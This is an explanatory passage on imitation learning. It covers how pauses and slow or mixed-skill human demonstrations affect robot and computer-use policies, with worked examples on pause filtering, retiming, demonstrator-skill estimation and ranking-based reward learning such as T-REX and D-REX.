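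Giving the program a memory does not necessarily help. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes policies that infer the previous action from past observations and repeat it. In the corridor log, repeating the previous action is correct in 15 of 17 cases, but a robot that starts at rest and follows this rule never moves. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) points out that such a policy has low error on held-out recordings as well as on training data. The usual check for overfitting therefore misses the problem, which appears only when the policy acts.

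### Removing pauses, or preventing them

*MoMaGen* deletes five-step stretches with almost no movement, which protects policies that have little memory. Li and colleagues trained two policies, one that receives two steps of history and one that receives only the current state, so neither policy's input shows how long the robot has been standing still.

The rule, applied literally to the corridor log, deletes all nine readings at position 5, including the one from which the walker steps forward, so the cleaned log jumps from position 4 to position 6. This is harmless if other walks show what to do at position 5, but if everyone pauses there long enough to trigger the rule, the program never learns how to leave. The rule would keep all the readings from a stop of up to four seconds. The best version of the Minecraft filter in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* also kept the shortest pauses, deleting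 only runs of three or more empty actions.

Researchers can also try to prevent pauses during recording. Fortier, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Affordance Generalization with BusyBox*, collected 1,993 demonstrations of a robot operating a box with switches, sliders, knobs and wires. They told operators to keep moving and to stay still only while something else was moving, such as a falling wire. Operators had 20 seconds for most tasks and 45 for inserting a wire. Every operator received the same guidance, so the study doesn't show how much the instructions helped. The researchers also recorded several hundred demonstrations that began in poses where earlier policies had got stuck, and found them especially useful for pulling wires and turning the knob.

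Operators told to keep moving have little time to think. *TelePreview* (Guo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) gives operators time to think by letting them freeze the real robot with a foot pedal and try out a movement on a virtual arm laid over the camera image. When the operator releases the pedal, a planning program moves the real arm to the chosen pose. The recording contains none of the trial movements, but the planning program generated the path it shows. Anyone inferring preferences from such data learns where the operator wanted the arm to be, but not which route they would have taken.

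### Pauses before difficult movements

Deleting pauses can remove information that a robot needs. In nine simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* found idling in 84.9% of failed attempts. The researchers then deleted small actions from the training data and had the robot carry out 40 planned steps between observations instead of 20. Idling fell to 3.5% of failures, but the robot often performed worse overall, even after extensive tuning. Deleting small actions probably removed some precise movements along with the pauses.

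The researchers therefore kept the pauses and used a program that detects when the robot stalls. The program then moves the robot's arms slightly toward their starting position, and the policy tries again from there. Without retraining, this raised average success by 4.4 percentage points in the simulated tasks. On a real robot hand inserting a connector, full insertions rose by 15 to 35 percentage points, though with only 20 trials per method. The hand's policy had learned from a simulated expert whose demonstrations contained no pauses, so deleting human pauses could not have prevented its idling.

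Idling can also guide further training. The program raises the probability of every action in successful attempts and lowers the probability of actions that led to idling in failed ones. This method added about three points to average success over learning from the successes alone. Because the penalty applies only to failed attempts, training still reinforces a pause before a successful grasp.

Yang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robotic Imitation Learning via Trajectory Standardization*, try to separate idle pauses from deliberate slowing. They measure the distance between two readings $i$ and $j$ by how far the robot's hand moved and how much its velocity changed:

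$$d(i,j) = \lambda_v\,\lVert p_j - p_i\rVert + \lambda_a \sum_{t=i}^{j-1} \lVert a_t \rVert$$

Here $p$ is the position of the hand, $a_t$ its acceleration, and the two $\lambda$s are weights. The program keeps a subset of readings in which neighbors are all about the same distance apart. Both terms are zero while the hand is still, so the program drops most of a pause. A hand that slows down before touching an object moves little but changes velocity, so the program keeps more of those readings. In early trials without the acceleration term, the program reduced "descend, grasp, lift" to "descend, lift".

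With one type of policy, this method achieved an average success rate of 71.8% over three real tasks, compared with 47.8% when keeping every third reading. Halving the acceleration weight lowered success from 72.2% to 45.8% at stacking cubes, but only from 72.2% to 69.4% at covering a cube with a cup. This is strong evidence that slow movement matters in delicate tasks. The formula distinguishes motion from stillness, but a person who brakes to answer the phone produces the same acceleration as one who brakes before a grasp, so it can't distinguish distraction from care.

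Other methods change the pace of a recording without cutting any of it. *DemoSpeedup* (2025) reports that even operators with over 100 hours of practice could not move robot arms as fluently as their own hands. It trains a policy on the slow recordings and speeds them up most where that policy's actions vary widely, assuming that consistent actions indicate precise work. But in *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation*, actions varied only about a sixth as much in idle states as elsewhere, so this method could treat a stall as precise work and speed it up too little.

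*Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* describes a program that learns how quickly people move along a given path when demonstrating tasks with a handheld device, which is faster than using remote control. The program then applies that pace to remote-controlled recordings. On 120 simulated tasks, the resulting policy succeeded more often than one sped up uniformly by the same factor.

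### Idle time in recordings of computers and games

In recordings of computer use, much of the idle time disappears when software turns raw input into a list of actions. For *OpenCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 22,625 tasks that people performed on their own computers. Their software reduces each mouse movement to its start and end, merges successive key presses into text, and pairs each action with a screenshot from just before it. The possible actions still include waiting for a few seconds.

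The researchers accepted recordings with mistakes because they wanted their model to learn to notice and correct errors. A language model compares the screenshots before and after each step and explains what went wrong if the step was incorrect or redundant. The researchers then do not train their model on that step. *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (2025) filters more strictly, using fixed rules to remove single steps or whole recordings that contain errors or other unwanted behavior. This leaves 312 recordings.

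Some data sets keep only waits that have a recognizable purpose. *T2T Technical Report* (2026), which extracts actions from tutorial videos, defines "wait" in its instructions for web videos as waiting for the page to change. A pause to think or answer the phone does not fit this definition.

Games show why a blanket rule about pauses is risky. *ActSWM* (2026), which trains models to predict how a game world responds to a player's actions, discards every frame without keyboard or mouse input and splits the recording at gaps longer than 150 milliseconds. The recorder in *Learning by Viewing* (2023) instead adds a waiting action with the exact duration when the time between two actions exceeds a threshold, because a player may have to wait for a ball to drop onto a paddle. *Player-1* (2026) counts a wait as one empty action in a 200-millisecond turn, but also uses automatic checks to screen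 recordings for activity.

These choices limit what anyone can infer later. Deleting a pause keeps a program from treating it as a preference, but also removes evidence of a difficult decision.

### How much slow demonstrations cost

*The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) measures how many inefficient demonstrations it takes to replace one good one. It uses robomimic, a public collection of robot demonstrations whose creators sorted six operators by experience and recorded 50 demonstrations from each operator for each task. The paper compares the two most experienced operators with the two least experienced on two simulated tasks. In Square, the robot places a square nut on a rod, and in Can, it moves a can from one bin to another.

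They trained nearly 1,000 behavior-cloning policies on data sets of different sizes and compositions. For each group $g$, they modeled the probability of success $P$ with $N$ demonstrations as

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = c_g + b \ln N$$

The slope $b$ is the same for both groups, so the inexperienced group needs a constant multiple $k$ of the experienced group's demonstrations to reach the same success rate. Setting the two success rates equal gives $k = e^{(c_{\text{exp}} - c_{\text{inexp}})/b}$.

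On Square, inexperienced operators' demonstrations lasted 1.93 times as long on average as experienced operators' demonstrations. With robomimic's usual limit of 25 seconds per attempt, $k$ was 1.55, so 62 demonstrations from inexperienced operators were as useful as 40 from experienced ones. The researchers then gave the same policies up to 100 seconds per attempt, without retraining them.

| | 25-second limit | 100-second limit |
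|---|---|---|
| Square: multiple $k$ | 1.55 | 1.11 |
| Can: multiple $k$ | 1.88 | 1.61 |
| Square: success with 100 experienced demonstrations | 55% | 57% |
| Square: success with 100 inexperienced demonstrations | 35% | 52% |
| Square: success with an even mix of 100 | 38% | 47% |

Most of the gap on Square therefore came from policies finishing late. The policies trained on inexperienced operators' demonstrations could usually do the task, but like their demonstrators they took longer. Even when they needed only one grasp, they took 1.95 times as long as the other policies to get from grasp to success, close to the ratio of 1.74 in the demonstrations. But about half of their late successes involved a lost grasp or a second one, so the delays came from fumbling as well as slow movement. On Can, most of the gap remained even with 100 seconds allowed, which suggests that those demonstrations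 were worse in ways that extra time couldn't fix.

Deleting pauses would not have closed the gap. When Guo and colleagues removed every step in which the robot's hand moved slower than two centimeters a second, the ratio of lengths on Square fell only from 1.93 to 1.81. The policies did pause more than the people they had copied. The two inexperienced operators paused for 5% and 11% of their Square demonstrations, whereas policies trained on all 100 of these demonstrations paused 22% of the time. (The policies' figure includes failed attempts, which may contain long stalls.)

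Slow demonstrations also cost more to record. On Square, hiring inexperienced operators would save money only if their hourly pay were below about a third of the experienced operators' pay, or just under half if the robot had 100 seconds. Once the demonstrations were recorded, though, keeping only those from the fast operators would have made the policy worse, because adding 40 demonstrations from inexperienced operators to 40 from experienced ones helped as much as adding about 18 more from experienced operators.

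The study covers two simulated tasks and four operators, and its error margins measure variation between training runs, not between operators. It is good evidence that the time limit can change the apparent quality of a demonstration, but the exact multiples may not apply to other teams.

### The extra cost of mixing operators

Suppose each demonstration were as useful in a mixed data set as in one from its own group. At the 25-second limit on Square, an inexperienced demonstration would be worth $1/1.55 = 0.65$ experienced ones, and an average demonstration in an even mix would be worth 0.82. Matching 100 experienced demonstrations would then take 122 mixed ones. It actually took 137, about 13% more.

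Allowing more time did not remove this penalty, which stayed between 13% and 14% at every limit from 20 to 200 seconds. With 100 demonstrations and a 100-second limit, policies trained on the mixed demonstrations succeeded less often than policies trained only on those from inexperienced operators, so a mixture does not simply act as an average of better and worse data.

One possible explanation is that longer demonstrations get too much weight in training. Robomimic's standard sampler picks moments at random from the whole data set, so the inexperienced half of an even mix supplies 66% of the training samples. To test this explanation, Guo and colleagues trained another 576 policies, half of them with a sampler that first picks a demonstration and then a moment within it. The penalty was 14% with the new sampler and 15% with the standard one, so equalizing the two groups' shares did not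 help.

The conflict seems to come partly from differences in style. With 40 demonstrations from a single experienced operator, the odds of success were about 1.8 times as high as with 40 drawn from both experienced operators. If one operator moves quickly through a position and another slowly, the same observation is paired with different actions, and a policy trained on both has to fit them all.

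Standardizing the pace does not clearly solve this. Yang and colleagues compared stacking data from one operator with the same number of demonstrations from three. When they kept every third reading, success fell from 48.6% with one operator to 22.2% with three. With their resampling method, it fell from 72.2% to 45.8%. They conclude that resampling absorbs the differences between operators. It did raise success for both data sets, but using three operators instead of one led to 19 fewer successes in 72 trials with either method. The added operators may also have been less skilled, so mixing may not explain the whole drop.

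### Estimating each demonstrator's skill

A program can try to work out for itself whom to trust. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, propose a method called ILEED that estimates each person's skill while it learns the policy. A simplified version works on the corridor, where the only actions are stepping forward and staying. Person $i$ follows a good policy $\pi$ with probability $\rho_i$ and otherwise picks one of the two actions at random:

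$$P_i(a \mid s) = \rho_i\,\pi(a \mid s) + \frac{1-\rho_i}{2}$$

The program doesn't know the good policy or anyone's skill $\rho_i$. It alternates between estimating the two, using the probability that a recorded action came from the good policy:

$$w_i(s,a) = \frac{\rho_i\,\pi(a \mid s)}{P_i(a \mid s)}$$

Suppose 20 people walk the corridor without stopping and another stops at position 5 for an eight-second phone call. The program starts by giving everyone a skill of 0.5. It also starts by copying the data, so it steps forward from position 5 with probability $21/29 = 0.72$. It then gives a weight of 0.59 to a step forward from position 5, 0.36 to a wait there, and 0.67 to a step anywhere else.

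Each person's new skill is the average weight of their actions, which is 0.66 for the 20 nonstop walkers and 0.52 for the interrupted one. The program then recalculates the policy, counting each action in proportion to its weight, which raises the probability of stepping forward from position 5 to 0.81. Repeating the two steps brings that probability to 1. The nonstop walkers end up with a skill of 1 and the interrupted walker with 1/9.

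The policy no longer copies the interruption caused by the phone call, but the program now models the interrupted walker as acting almost at random. Each of that person's ten steps forward has a weight of 0.2, although they were as good as anyone else's. ILEED reduces this loss of useful data by letting estimated skill vary with the state, so a program can give the person's actions less weight only at position 5.

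The method also needs enough people who did not stop. With only five nonstop walkers, the best-fitting explanation is that everyone is fully skilled and that waiting at position 5 is the right choice 57% of the time. The best-fitting explanation changes at nine nonstop walkers. If most people hesitate at the same spot, more data will strengthen the inference that hesitation is skillful.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality*, learn a weight for each state and action instead of for each person. A separate measure of the policy's performance guides these weights, so the method need not treat a common mistake as good behavior. But someone has to supply that measure, and a time limit built into it would again lower the weight of slow, careful work.

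Later methods score whole demonstrations. As Guo and colleagues describe them, DemInf (2025) measures how much a demonstration contributes to the statistical link between states and actions, and CUPID (2025) estimates how it affects the finished policy's performance. ReTVL instead weights actions, using a value model trained on marked corrections. The DemInf paper compares its scores with robomimic's experience labels. On the Square task, those labels largely separate fast operators from slow ones, so agreement with them is weak evidence that a score measures anything beyond speed.

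The labels are also too coarse to serve as weights. In a smaller test on Square, the two inexperienced operators needed 1.41 and 2.53 times as many demonstrations as the average experienced operator. An operator from the middle group needed 1.58 times as many, more than the better inexperienced operator. Each figure comes from only three training runs, but the results support estimating each person's skill individually.

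### Learning from the order of demonstrations

Weighting helps a program choose what to copy, while ranking can let it do better than anyone it has observed. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, a method that needs demonstrations ranked from worst to best. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula from preference comparisons to search for a reward function that gives higher-ranked demonstrations higher totals. A program then learns to maximize that reward function by trial and error.

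Suppose three people walk toward a door at position 10, but after ten seconds they have only reached positions 3, 5 and 7. A judge ranks them from worst to best in that order. If a program assumes that the reward changes steadily with position, it will infer from the ranking that farther is better, and a machine trained on that reward will walk all the way to the door. T-REX, a method that learns a reward from ranked demonstrations, often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration in tests on Atari games and simulated robots.

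This success depends on what the program assumes about places nobody reached, because the ranking contains no evidence about them. A reward function that peaks at position 7 fits the ranking just as well, but a machine that used it would stop three steps short. If there were a staircase beyond position 7, the steadily rising reward would send the machine down the stairs.

Extrapolation also fails when the order reflects duration instead of quality. Take two walks to the door, one nonstop and one with an eight-second phone call at position 5, and suppose the judge ranks the faster one higher. The walks differ only in eight extra readings at position 5. If $r_5$ is the reward for a second there, the probability of this ranking is

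$$P(\text{nonstop} \succ \text{interrupted}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{8 r_5}}$$

The program can raise this probability only by making $r_5$ more negative, so it assigns the whole penalty to position 5. This is the opposite of the error in inverse reinforcement learning, where the same call made position 5 look attractive. A machine with the new reward function would take the side passage to avoid a good stretch of corridor.

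Now suppose the slower walker had stopped to check a note, found the right door, and earned the higher rank for that. If the program receives only positions, it has to make $r_5$ positive, and the machine may stay at position 5 forever. Comparing clips of equal length removes the direct effect of duration but doesn't fix this error, because clips from the slower walk still show position 5 more often. The judge's ranking is correct in this example, and the error arises because the record leaves out the note.

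Ranking robomimic's Square demonstrations by the operators' experience would carry a similar risk. The ranking makes sense if the robot has 25 seconds to finish the task. If it has 100 seconds, demonstrations from the more and less experienced operators are almost equally useful, and a reward function fitted to the ranking would mostly reward speed.

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2020) presents D-REX, which doesn't need a human to rank the demonstrations. It clones a policy from unranked demonstrations, runs it with increasing amounts of random noise, and assumes that noisier runs are worse. This assumption is reasonable for a policy that mostly works, since random actions usually spoil good behavior. D-REX then learns a reward function from this automatic ranking, as T-REX does from a human one.

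D-REX can fail when the cloned policy has copied a pause. Suppose the policy always steps forward except at position 5, where it always stays. Without noise, the walker never reaches the door. If D-REX replaces one action in five with a random choice between stepping and staying, the walker takes an average of ten seconds to leave position 5 and another ten for the rest of the corridor. D-REX still ranks the noisy walker below the one that never leaves position 5, because it assumes that more noise makes a policy worse. It then infers that the demonstrators wanted to stand at position 5.
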